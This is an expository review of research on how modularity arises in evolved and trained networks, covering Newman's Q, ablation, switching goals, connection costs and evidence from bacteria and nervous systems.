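# When learning and evolution produce modular structure

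## What modularity means and how it is measured

A system is modular when it divides into parts that work largely on their own. A car is modular, since a mechanic can replace the battery without touching the brakes. Living things are modular too. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews examples at every scale: proteins made of almost independent pieces that evolution can exchange, clusters in the networks of genes and chemical reactions that run a cell, organs, body plans, and compartments in food webs.

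Unlike natural evolution, computer simulations of evolution usually produce circuits that work but have few distinct parts. In these simulations, researchers set a fixed goal, let circuits mutate and keep the better ones. Even a network that starts out modular rapidly evolves connections that lower its modularity and raise its fitness, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. Lorenz and colleagues say this is to be expected because modular designs are only a tiny fraction of all possible designs, and the best design for a job is often not modular. So natural evolution presumably involves something that the simple simulations lack. The question of what produces modularity also arises for artificial neural networks, which learn by a different procedure and whose internal organisation is still disputed.

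### Nearly decomposable systems

The social scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside are rooms with well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

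Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, and the building shows the two properties that define how these systems behave. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. For example, one thermometer per neighbouring room is enough to predict how a room will warm or cool over the coming days. A table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles has the same structure. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and the rest are small or zero. Simon thought that a great many systems in nature have a table like this, although very few of all conceivable systems do.

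Simon's explanation was a parable about two watchmakers. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, then ten of the larger units into a watch. He loses only a few parts' worth of work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes only about 44 watches in a million attempts, and Simon estimated that a watch takes Tempus roughly 4,000 times as long as it takes Hora. Complex things are therefore more likely to have time to form if they are built from stable parts.

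The argument depends on unfinished work falling apart. In most computer simulations nothing does, because each generation inherits a complete circuit from the last. Other explanations are therefore possible, but understanding them requires knowing how the two procedures work.

### Simulated evolution and gradient descent

Simulated evolution starts with a population of randomly generated networks and a task. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) uses a widely used task from earlier work, in which each network receives an image of eight pixels and must answer whether certain patterns appear on both the left half and the right half. The program shows every network all 256 possible images, and a network's fitness is the percentage it answers correctly. Fitter networks tend to leave more offspring, which are copies with random changes (mutations) to their connections.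 The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats, in this case 25,000 times. Because selection depends only on fitness, a mutation that connects the left half of the circuit to the right half survives as easily as any other, provided the answers stay correct.

Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI, works on a single network. The network consists of units, each of which adds up the signals it receives, multiplies each signal by an adjustable number called a weight, and passes the result through a simple function to the next units. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Calculus then gives, for every weight at once, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands or millions of times. Researchers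 can also add a penalty term to the loss, so that the program minimises

total loss = error on the task + λ × (cost of the weights),

where λ sets how much the cost counts. If the cost is the sum of the weights' absolute values, it is an L1 penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero. If it is the sum of their squares, it is an L2 penalty, closely related to the common practice of weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Evolution can carry a similar term. In one model that Lorenz and colleagues describe, a network's fitness falls both with its errors and with the size of its connections.

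### Structural modularity and the score Q

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural modularity from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular when connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. It is functionally modular when different tasks depend on different parts, so that damage to one part impairs one task and spares the others. A module in the full sense, a part that does its own job and depends little on the rest, has both properties to some degree. But a network can have one without the other, and it may even keep its tasks separate in different subspaces (sets of directions in the joint activity of many units) without giving them separate units.

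Structure is the easier of the two to measure. The obvious approach would be to look for a division of the network with few links between the groups, but the physicist Mark Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out the flaw: put every unit in one group and there are no links between groups at all. What matters is whether a division has fewer links between its groups than chance would produce. Newman's score, Q, builds that comparison in:

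Q = sum over groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number of links inside the group, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of links attached to it. The first term, l/L, is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected there by chance. Every link has two ends, so the network has 2L ends, of which d belong to the group. If all the links were cut and their ends rejoined at random, the probability that a given link had both ends in the group would be about (d/2L)².

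A network of six nodes that form two triangles, joined by one extra link, has seven links. Each triangle has three links inside it, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. A worse division gets a lower score. Moving one of the two bridging nodes into the other triangle's group lowers Q to 0.12, and treating all six nodes as one group lowers it to exactly zero. Removing the bridge raises Q to 0.5, the most that two equal groups can reach. Béna and Goodman (2021) note in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that the maximum for g equal groups is 1 − 1/g.

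For a neural network, the units are the nodes and the connections are the links. Amer and Maul (2019) observe in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* that most researchers ignore the direction of signals to keep the calculation manageable. A computer then searches for the division with the highest Q, which is used as the network's score. The search is only approximate because the number of possible divisions grows at least exponentially with network size.

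Q can also be higher for a division that merges distinct modules. *Quality functions in community detection* (Fortunato, 2007) describes a ring of 30 fully connected clusters of five nodes, with a single link between neighbouring clusters. Anyone looking at a drawing of this network would count 30 modules, but Q is higher when the clusters are merged in pairs (0.888) than when they are kept separate (0.876). The larger the network, the larger the modules that can be merged in this way.

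### Why random networks matter

A Q of 0.3 or 0.4 often counts as a sign of real modules, a rule of thumb that Fortunato reports but advises readers to treat with caution. The main reason for caution is that random networks can score higher. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral considered 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link, which gives about 400 links in all. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal groups, each group will contain around 8 links. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some division does far better by chance, and the best one typically has about 36 links in each group. Together the seven groups then hold 252 of the 400 links, so Q is about 0.63 − 0.14 = 0.49, well above the Q of the two triangles.

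The Q of a random network depends on its density as well as its size. The same paper gives an approximate formula for this Q, which puts the 200-node example at 0.54 and a version with four times as many links at 0.21. Any procedure that removes connections from a network will therefore tend to raise Q, whether or not it organises anything, and several explanations of modularity rely on removing connections. Because Q alone is weak evidence of modularity, a fair test generates many random networks with the same number of nodes and links, finds the best division of each, and measures how far the real network's Q exceeds theirs.

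### Ablation and double dissociation

Researchers find out what a part of a network does by damaging it and seeing which abilities suffer, since counting links cannot show this. In an artificial network, this damage is called ablation. The experimenter sets the activity of chosen units to zero, to its average, or to what it would have been on a different input.

Suppose a network can both add numbers and correct spelling, and gets 90% right on each. Ablating group A cuts its addition score to 40% and leaves spelling at 89%. Group A may be the addition module, or addition may simply be more fragile than spelling, so that any damage affects it more. Ablating group B, which is the same size, cuts spelling to 45% and leaves addition at 88%. Fragility cannot explain both results, because addition would have to be both more and less fragile than spelling. This pattern is called a double dissociation,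 and neuropsychologists have long looked for it in patients with brain injuries.

Current language models show something close to this. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six models, and ablated them. Ablating the neurons for a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on everything else. Ablating the neurons for a task that involved reasoning about the physical world lowered accuracy by 16.0% on other physical tasks and by 4.1% elsewhere, which shows that functional modularity comes in degrees. Models that lost language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned well, while models that lost physical-reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. Functions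 within language are less cleanly separated. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts the effects of ablation by the categories doctors use for aphasia (language loss after brain injury), found separate circuits for different language functions, but the resulting deficits were heavily entangled.

Ablation can also mislead when two parts can each do the same job. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who damages one part at a time will wrongly conclude that neither is involved. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations, can give biased answers.

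### What is at stake for AI, and the proposed causes

Modules have practical benefits for people who build AI systems or have to decide whether to trust them. Amer and Maul point out that errors are easier to find and fix when each part has its own function, and a fault in one part need not bring down the rest. Another of Simon's examples shows how much easier a search is when parts can be checked separately. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Someone searching blindly for the whole combination would try fifty billion billion combinations on average, but if each dial clicks when it is right, the average falls to five hundred settings. Similarly, an inspector checking a network of ten independent parts, each with a hundred possible states, would have a thousand states to look at. If the parts are thoroughly entangled, every combination of states may behave differently, and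 there would be too many combinations for any inspector to check.

When Clune and colleagues wrote, biologists had reached no consensus on what produces modules, and they suspected that several forces act together. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides the biological explanations into those in which modules bring an advantage that selection can act on and those in which they arise as a side effect of something else. Including ideas from machine learning, there are roughly eight candidates. Goals may change over time while their subgoals stay the same. Connections may be penalized, or most weights may be forced to zero. Noise or a limited energy supply may restrict how many units can be active at once. Units may have positions in space, with long connections penalized more than short ones. Two tasks may interfere when they share the same units.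 Networks may grow by copying pieces of themselves, which leaves repeated parts. Or the tasks themselves may consist of separable pieces, in which case ordinary training might find the modules without any extra pressure.

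## The case for changing goals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon argued in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) that simulated evolution produces so few modules because its goal never changes. In nature, the tasks an organism faces do change, but often only in part. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, who summarises the argument in *Evolution of Modularity*, gives the example of animals in a new environment. They may need to eat different food or move differently, but they still breathe and reproduce in the same way.

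Kashtan and Alon used the term "modularly varying" for goals that change over time but always combine the same subgoals, each time in a new way. An organism with a separate part for each subgoal can adapt to such a change by altering one part or the links between parts. If every part depends on every other, a change that helps with one subgoal is likely to disturb the rest. Kashtan and Alon therefore expected modules to evolve in a simulation that kept recombining the same subgoals.

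### Logic circuits and a simple retina

They tried this on two systems. One was a logic circuit made of NAND gates, which output 0 if both of their inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. The circuit received four inputs, each of them 0 or 1, and had to compute

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

The expression x XOR y is true when exactly one of x and y is 1. The first goal combined two XORs with an AND. After 20 generations the program changed the AND to an OR, and it kept switching between them every 20 generations. Both goals use the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them.

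*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) shows a typical circuit evolved under a fixed goal and another evolved under switching goals. The fixed-goal circuit has ten gates and no distinct parts. The switching-goal circuit has eleven gates in three modules, two that each compute an XOR and one that computes AND or OR. When the goal changes, only the connections that turn AND into OR have to change, and mutations that rewire them spread quickly through the population.

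The other system was a small neural network that performed the eight-pixel retina task, which Clune and colleagues later adopted. Networks that evolved to compute only "left AND right" (whether there is a pattern on both sides) were not modular. When the goal alternated between "left AND right" and "left OR right", the networks evolved two modules, which each processed one side, and a small final part that combined their outputs. Again, only the final part had to change at each switch.

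To compare networks of different sizes, Kashtan and Alon used a normalised version of Newman's Q:

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average Q of randomised networks whose nodes have the same number of links as in the real network, and Qmax is an upper limit on Q. A network no more modular than chance scores 0.

Switching goals also made evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) counted how many generations a population took to solve a goal perfectly from a random start. Populations under switching goals needed fewer generations, and the advantage was larger for harder goals. In the logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the time under a fixed goal raised to the power 0.7, so a goal that takes 100 times as long as another to reach under fixed conditions has a speedup about 25 times as large. Goals that changed at random, without common subgoals, usually produced neither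 modules nor good solutions, and they rarely made evolution faster.

### Why switching works: an example with two goals

The simulations show that switching can produce modules, but they are too complicated to show exactly why. Kashtan and colleagues therefore built a model that they could solve with algebra. It replaces the circuit with a matrix, which is a table of weights. With two inputs and two outputs, the matrix [(a, b); (c, d)] gives

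first output = a × first input + b × second input
second output = c × first input + d × second input

The matrix is modular if b and c are zero, because each output then depends only on its own input. Its fitness is

F = − (squared error of the outputs) − ε × (a² + b² + c² + d²)

up to a constant, where ε is a small number that sets how much the weights cost. This is the same kind of cost as an L2 penalty in the training of neural networks.

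Goal 1 is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). This requires a + b = 1 and c + d = 1, and infinitely many matrices meet both conditions. Two of them are:

- [(1, 0); (0, 1)], which is modular and costs 2ε
- [(½, ½); (½, ½)], which is mixed and costs ε

Both matrices give the right output, so the choice between them depends on the penalty for their weights. The mixed matrix has the smaller penalty because weights are squared before they are added. Two weights of ½ add ¼ + ¼ = ½, while a single weight of 1 adds 1. A fixed goal therefore leads to a non-modular design, even though a modular one would also give the right output.

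Goal 2 is to turn the input (1, −1) into the output (1, −1), which requires a − b = 1 and c − d = −1. On its own, this goal selects a different mixed matrix, [(½, −½); (−½, ½)]. Only the modular matrix meets all four conditions.

But the population never faces both goals at once, so some process has to lead it to the matrix that satisfies both. In the model, the weights change in whichever direction raises fitness most steeply. When the outputs are wrong, the slope is steep and the weights change quickly. Once the outputs are right, only the small penalty on the weights still changes them, and they drift slowly towards the solution with the smallest penalty. With ε = 0.01, this drift is about 200 times slower than error correction.

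Suppose the population has spent a long time under goal 1, so that all four weights are about ½. Then the goal switches. The input (1, −1) now gives (0, 0) instead of the correct (1, −1). The steepest way to raise the first output is to raise a and lower b by equal amounts, and the error disappears when a = 1 and b = 0. In the same way, c falls to 0 and d rises to 1. The population therefore reaches the modular matrix after a single switch.

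When goal 1 returns, this matrix already solves it, so there is no error to correct. The weights begin to drift back towards ½, but the next switch reverses the drift. The drift takes roughly 1/ε, so the matrix stays close to modular as long as the goal switches again in much less time than that. In larger examples, one switch is usually not enough, and the weights zigzag between the two goals' sets of solutions until they reach the place where the sets meet.

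In the logic circuits, the two sets of solutions do not overlap, because no circuit can compute AND and OR with the same wiring. Kashtan and colleagues therefore also studied goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. The population then settles where the solutions to the different goals lie close together, and moves a short distance from one to the next whenever the goal changes. This lets it adapt quickly, but another matrix always has a lower penalty for the current goal. In one example with three inputs, the modular solution has a penalty of 5ε, compared with 3.7ε for the best mixed one.

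The model also helps explain why switching speeds up evolution. Under a fixed goal, the population reaches the best matrix only by slow drift. When goals switch, the solutions to one goal lie on a steep slope of the other, so every move is fast. The comparison with the circuits is loose, though. In the model, a population with a fixed goal gives the right outputs almost at once and is slow only to find the weights with the lowest penalty, whereas in the circuits the slow part is finding any perfect solution. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks the local maxima that trap evolution in more complex systems, and they expect these to make the advantage of switching even greater.

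### What the goals must be like

Switching between goals selects a design that suits all of them, and that design is modular only if the goals consist of separable subgoals. Two goals chosen at random usually have no solution in common, and a population that switches between them stays near the point where their solutions are closest and does both jobs badly. Some pairs of goals share a solution that isn't modular, and switching between those leads just as quickly to a non-modular matrix. Kashtan and colleagues accept that modularity depends on the goals, and describe the modularity of evolved structures as "an internal representation of the modularity found in the world".

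In the linear model, the goals do not have to alternate. The modular matrix would still be the best one if fitness depended on both goals at the same time. Modularity there depends on the population having to meet several demands, and changing the goal is one way to impose them. The logic circuits are different, because a circuit with one output cannot give the answers for both AND and OR at the same time.

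Modules also disappear if the goals stop changing. When goal 1 becomes permanent, the weights drift back to the mixed matrix over a time of about 1/ε. The theory predicts that traits under steady demands will not be modular. Wentworth's example is the ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell. Its job hardly varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Kashtan and colleagues also cite evidence that ribosomal proteins tend to be less modular than proteins found in only a few cell types.

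Hearts and livers fit the theory less well, because they have done much the same jobs for hundreds of millions of years and are still separate organs. A supporter could reply that the demands on each organ still rise and fall independently, but this is hard to check, and examples chosen after the fact can support almost any explanation. A better test would compare many species whose environments vary by different amounts.

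### Bacteria from variable and stable habitats

Parter, Kashtan and Alon carried out such a test in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. A bacterium's metabolism is a network whose nodes are substances and whose links are the chemical reactions that turn one substance into another. One subgoal of this network is making the amino acid histidine. A bacterium has to make its own histidine when its surroundings contain none, but can import it otherwise. A changing habitat therefore changes the combination of subgoals the bacterium has to meet.

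The study covered 117 species in six classes of habitat, from the most stable (35 species that depend on a host) to the most variable (three species that live in soil). Qm rose with the variability of the habitat, with a correlation of 0.63. However, bacteria from variable habitats also have larger networks, which could affect the score. The correlation was still 0.59 when Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 nodes. When they removed the effect of size statistically, it fell to 0.24, which is much weaker but still statistically significant.

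Two related bacteria show how modules might be lost. *E. coli* moves between its host and the outside world and has separate pathways for making histidine and for making purines, which are building blocks of DNA. Each pathway produces a substance called AICAR. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so it must make histidine constantly. Its purine pathway can rely on the AICAR from the histidine pathway, and the two pathways have partly merged. Parter and colleagues also point out that energy metabolism, which every species needs in every habitat, is less modular than the rest of the network.

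Later work has weakened this evidence. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the comparison for 115 of the species. The correlation between modularity and habitat was 0.31 with an early version of the reaction database, but −0.03 with an updated version in which the average network had 59% more substances. The new data lowered modularity most in bacteria from variable habitats, where many of the added reactions linked substances already in the network. So the original result may have depended on which reactions biologists knew about at the time. Takemoto does not rule out an effect of habitat, and calls for a better definition of habitat variability.

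The size of the metabolism is another possible explanation. Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, found the same pattern as Parter and colleagues in a larger set of 806 microbes, but the number of enzymes also rose with habitat variability. The number of enzymes correlated with modularity at 0.85, even after normalisation. When they grouped species with similar numbers of enzymes, modularity differed significantly by habitat in only 4 of 16 groups.

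One of Zhou and Nakhleh's comparisons does favour the theory. Bacteria that can live with or without oxygen have more modular networks than bacteria that always need it, although the two groups do not differ significantly in number of enzymes. But Zhou and Nakhleh note that cause and effect could be the other way round, because a species with a modular metabolism may adapt more easily and so spread to more kinds of habitat.

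Even a solid correlation would not show that modules evolve because they speed up adaptation. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) found that having to survive in several chemical environments promoted modularity in models of whole metabolisms. Modules could instead be a by-product of this requirement. If so, bacteria from variable habitats could be more modular because they have to cope with more conditions. This situation resembles the version of the linear model in which both goals apply at once.

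### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Other researchers have had mixed results with changing goals. In 2022 a group working on AI safety evolved small neural networks on the retina task, and the networks were not modular under either fixed or switching goals. The group tried different mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents. Their selection procedure was simpler than Kashtan and Alon's, and they had not repeated the experiment with logic circuits, so this was not an exact replication. Still, if changing goals are a main reason living things are modular, the effect should not depend on such details.

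To explain the failure, the group suggested that if the same two goals alternate for thousands of generations, evolution may find an entangled network in which a few mutations happen to turn the answers for AND into the answers for OR. Such a network handles that switch at least as well as a modular one, and would do badly only if it faced a different goal. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to draw each new goal from a large set with the same subgoals, so that the networks rarely or never face the same goal twice. The group had not yet tested this, and their simulation may also have been unable to find modular networks at all. Clune and colleagues did get modules on the same task with a fixed goal, by adding a penalty for connections.

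Simulated gene networks have also failed to become modular under alternating goals. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* models hosts evolving against parasites, where the pattern of gene activity that is best for the host keeps alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of settings, nor in a version where only half of the genes mattered to the contest. The latter result counts against one possible explanation, that the whole pattern alternated and left no constant part around which a module could form. Earlier researchers had obtained modular gene networks by selecting for several partly overlapping activity patterns, but their model differed in several other ways.

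Experiments with gradient descent have given weak positive results. In one informal experiment, networks received images of two handwritten digits side by side. Some learned to add the digits. Others learned to compute a × (first digit) + b × (second digit), where a and b were random whole numbers from −8 to 8 that changed after every ten passes through the data. This is close to the remedy for the retina task, because the final calculation keeps changing but always requires recognising both digits.

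The experimenter then replaced one digit and measured how much the activity inside the network changed. In a modular network, the units that process the other digit should not respond. The average change was about 0.68 for the networks with a fixed goal and 0.55 for those with varying goals, around 20% less. These averages came from about four training runs of each kind, and some of the networks with varying goals failed to learn anything. The experimenter was also unsure whether the measure captured modularity.

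Chen and Murata ran a larger test on real photographs in *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020). They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. Over 600 passes through the images, a network alternated between learning to recognise airplanes and learning to recognise trucks, using the same outputs for both. The program also applied a form of weight decay, shrinking the weights in the network's filters by 1% at a time. Kashtan and Alon's simulations had also penalised networks, in their case for having more than a certain number of components.

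The network with switching goals ended with a Q of 0.204, compared with 0.187 for a network that learned only to recognise airplanes. Untrained networks averaged 0.142. The difference was larger in a test with birds as one of the goals (0.220 against 0.186), and modularity tended to rise further as the number of goals grew from two to eight. Networks with switching goals also learned a new category, such as cats, more quickly, though they were less accurate on the goals they trained on. The goals may not have been modular in Kashtan and Alon's sense, because Chen and Murata assumed that categories share features such as edges and curves but did not build the goals from known subgoals.

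A network trained only on airplanes, with its weights shrunk in the same way, had a Q of 0.200. About three quarters of the gain from 0.187 to 0.204 therefore appeared without any change of goal.

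## The case for connection costs

Chen and Murata's result with a fixed goal fits an earlier argument by Clune and colleagues, based on simulated evolution, that a cost on connections is enough to produce modules. In their view, modules evolve because connections have a cost, and faster adaptation is a side benefit. An organism has to build and maintain each connection and supply the energy for its signals, and long connections also delay signals. The neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested in 1899 that saving on wiring might produce modules as a by-product, but nobody had tested the idea in simulated evolution before Clune and colleagues.

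The proposal also addresses a gap in the argument that changing goals produce modularity. Adapting quickly helps only when the environment changes, which may not happen for many generations, so selection for adaptability is indirect and perhaps weak. This selection also cannot start until a network is modular enough to adapt faster than its competitors. Connection costs, however, reduce fitness in every generation.

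### Evolving networks for accuracy and low cost

Clune and colleagues evolved networks on the retina task with the fixed goal "left AND right". One condition selected for accuracy alone, and the other selected for both accuracy and low connection cost. Each condition had 50 runs, with 1,000 networks per generation. Each network had at most 14 units between its inputs and its output.

The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The inputs and the output had fixed positions on a plane, and the program placed the other units where they made this sum smallest. A connection's weight did not affect its cost.

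One way to pursue two aims is to combine them into a single score, as gradient descent does with the factor λ. Clune and colleagues instead used a multi-objective algorithm, which keeps the aims separate. One network "dominates" another if it is at least as good on both aims and better on at least one. Suppose network A gets 98% right with a connection cost of 100, B gets 98% right with a connection cost of 140, and C gets 99% right with a connection cost of 160. A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other, because C is more accurate and A has a lower connection cost.

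To choose a parent, the program picks two networks at random and keeps the dominant one. If neither dominates, it keeps the one with fewer close neighbours in accuracy and cost, which maintains a range of trade-offs in the population. Clune and colleagues assumed that accuracy matters more than wiring in nature, so the program considers cost in only a quarter of comparisons, chosen at random. C beats A in the other three quarters, where the program ignores cost.

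The two conditions gave very different networks:

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which left and right inputs fell into separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solved the left half perfectly and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy of the best network | 98% | 100% |

Clune and colleagues suggest that adding a connection cost improved accuracy because networks with lower costs have fewer connections to get right, and because a mutation in a modular network disturbs less of it. They also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity (Q). They found perfect networks throughout this range, including many that had high connection costs and were not modular. Among the perfect networks with lower costs, however, modularity tended to rise as cost fell.

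Several control experiments narrow down the cause. Replacing the connection cost with a random number, so that the algorithm still had two objectives, did not have the same effect, but counting connections instead of measuring their length did. Shuffling the positions of the inputs left Q at 0.35, so the modules did not depend on the left pixels being close together. The result also held for two sets of logic problems, where networks with a connection cost formed separate modules in nearly every run and networks without one almost never did.

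### Connection costs and changing goals compared

Clune and colleagues then ran both conditions with a goal that switched between "left AND right" and "left OR right". Switching produced modules without a connection cost, unlike in the failed attempt of 2022. At the most effective rate of switching, these networks were about as modular as those that evolved with a connection cost and a fixed goal. When the goal changed too slowly, switching had less effect, and connection costs produced significantly more modularity. Either cause was enough to produce modules in this simulation, and networks that had both were the most modular.

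Clune and colleagues also tested how fast the networks adapted. They collected 50 perfect networks from each condition, changed the goal, and let each one evolve again 50 times. Going from AND to OR took a median of 3 generations for networks with a connection cost and 65 for those without. Going from OR to AND took a median of 12 generations with the cost and about 222 without. The cost still applied to the first group after the switch, so the cost itself may have contributed to their speed.

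These results suggest that the two explanations could fit together, with connection costs producing the first modules and selection for adaptability then favouring more of them.

### From modules to hierarchy

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, asked whether connection costs also produce modules made of smaller modules, like the subassemblies in Hora's watches. Their main task took eight inputs, each 0 or 1. A network could solve it by applying AND to each neighbouring pair, XOR to each pair of results, and AND to the last two. The input 00 11 01 11, for example, becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, then 1, 1, and finally 1. Only the final answer counted towards fitness, so networks could reach it in other ways.

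Across 30 runs per condition, networks with and without a connection cost reached similar accuracy, but those with a cost found a solution sooner. They were also more modular and more hierarchical, and they computed significantly more of the intermediate steps. Networks without a cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer.

Modularity and hierarchy rose together in these networks, with a correlation of 0.92, so Mengistu and colleagues added a condition that rewarded accuracy, low connection cost and a low Q. The resulting networks were no more modular than those selected for accuracy alone, but they were more hierarchical, computed more of the intermediate steps and adapted faster to a new task. A network can therefore break a problem into its parts without scoring high on Q, and modularity cannot be the only reason networks with low connection costs adapt quickly. Mengistu and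 colleagues accept that sparsity, which means having few of the possible connections, might explain some or all of the advantage.

### Wiring in real nervous systems

Real nervous systems seem to economise on wiring. Most connections between neurons are short, according to *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*. An animal can also save wire by placing neurons close to those they connect with. Gushchin and Tang (2015) tested this in a small worm in *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*. They held its sensory and motor neurons in place, since muscles and sense organs may determine where those go, and calculated the best positions for the neurons in between. They tried three measures of cost, and the real layout came closest to the optimum when cost was straight-line length. Squared length, which Clune and colleagues used, fitted less well.

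But brains do not use as little wire as they could. They contain many long connections, and *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* found that none of 280 people had an optimal layout of brain regions. A likely reason is that long connections let a signal reach a distant region in fewer steps.

This does not refute the case for connection costs, which only requires wiring to have some effect on fitness. The size of that effect is not known. There is much less evidence for networks without physical wires, such as gene networks. Clune and colleagues suggest that each extra regulator of a gene takes up DNA that the cell must copy, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

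### Modules, or just fewer connections?

The most serious objection is that a connection cost may raise Q merely by making networks sparser. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, found an average Q of 0.135 in random networks with ten nodes and 50 connections, and 0.278 in those with 20. Clune and colleagues reported Q without correcting for this, so some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 could come from sparsity alone. Their own data give reason to suspect this, because a connection cost also raised Q on a task that needed information from all eight pixels and had no separate halves, though by less than on the retina task.

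The best reply is that the networks also divided up the work. In 39% of runs with a connection cost, one unit gave the right answer for the left half of every image and another did so for the right half. Deleting connections at random is unlikely to produce this division. Clune and colleagues also found that no modules appeared when they made mutations that remove connections ten times as likely as those that add them. This reply is weaker than it looks, because those networks did not end up with fewer connections either.

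Espinosa-Soto tested the effect of sparsity separately in a model of gene networks. Ten genes switched each other on and off until they settled into a pattern of activity. Selection first favoured one target pattern, and later favoured networks that could produce two patterns, depending on their starting state. Five genes had the same activity in both patterns, and the other five differed. A connection between the two groups could therefore do harm, for instance by switching off a gene that should have stayed on.

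A network's modularity score was the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded random networks with the same number of connections. Selection for the second pattern raised the average score from −0.14 to 2.57 without making the networks sparser. The score rose from 0.07 to 1.29 even in networks with about 70 of the 100 possible connections, so modules do not require sparsity. Under selection for a single pattern, changing the mutation rates so that networks had fewer connections did not raise modularity, so sparsity alone was not enough to produce modules. Under selection for both patterns, the same change raised the score from 2.17 to 2.89.

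Sparsity therefore strengthened an effect that had another cause, and the same may be true of the retina result. The retina task contains two separate questions, and the connection cost may strengthen a tendency to answer them separately. The comparison is imperfect because Espinosa-Soto made networks sparse by changing how mutations occur rather than by penalizing connections.

Sparsity alone also seems insufficient to explain the modularity of real gene networks. Espinosa-Soto examined 12 networks that control development in plants and animals, and all 12 were more modular than random networks with the same number of connections. If each network had been equally likely to fall above or below the random average, the chance of all 12 falling above it would be about 1 in 4,000.

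### Small tasks with obvious parts

The evidence for connection costs comes mostly from tiny networks on tasks that researchers chose because they divide neatly into parts. Tosh notes in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* that most earlier studies used 50 nodes or fewer. Tosh used 145. Networks of that size with a fixed modular design performed slightly better than non-modular ones, but when the connections could evolve under selection for performance, the networks became no more modular than chance. They got stuck on non-modular designs that no small change could improve. The experiment included no connection cost, so it supports the claim that selection for performance alone is not enough to produce modularity, but leaves open whether adding a cost would work at this scale.

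Some evidence comes from outside the retina and logic tasks. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) describes work on communication networks inside computer chips, where giving cost more weight led to more modular designs.

A test with physical robots gave less clear results. In *Modularity and sparsity*, Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016) evolved controllers for ten small swimming robots that gathered light. They imposed no explicit connection cost but expected better controllers to be sparser and more modular. Over ten generations average fitness doubled, but neither sparsity nor modularity followed the same trend. Within each generation, selection favoured robots with fewer connections to their motors, and it indirectly favoured modularity because sparser controllers tended to be more modular. The experiment was small, and a programming error made the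 controllers' outputs oscillate wildly.

### How much a connection should cost

The result could also depend on how heavily the cost counts. If it always counts as much as accuracy, a network with almost no connections is hard to eliminate, since few others have a lower cost, and the population may fill up with low-cost networks that do the task badly. But Clune and colleagues report similar results when the cost counted in every comparison, at least with a fixed goal. Mengistu and colleagues found the same when it counted in 25%, 50% and 100% of comparisons. Their simulations also needed a reward for networks that behaved differently from the rest of the population. Without that reward, evolution did not reliably find working networks, whether or not there was a connection cost.

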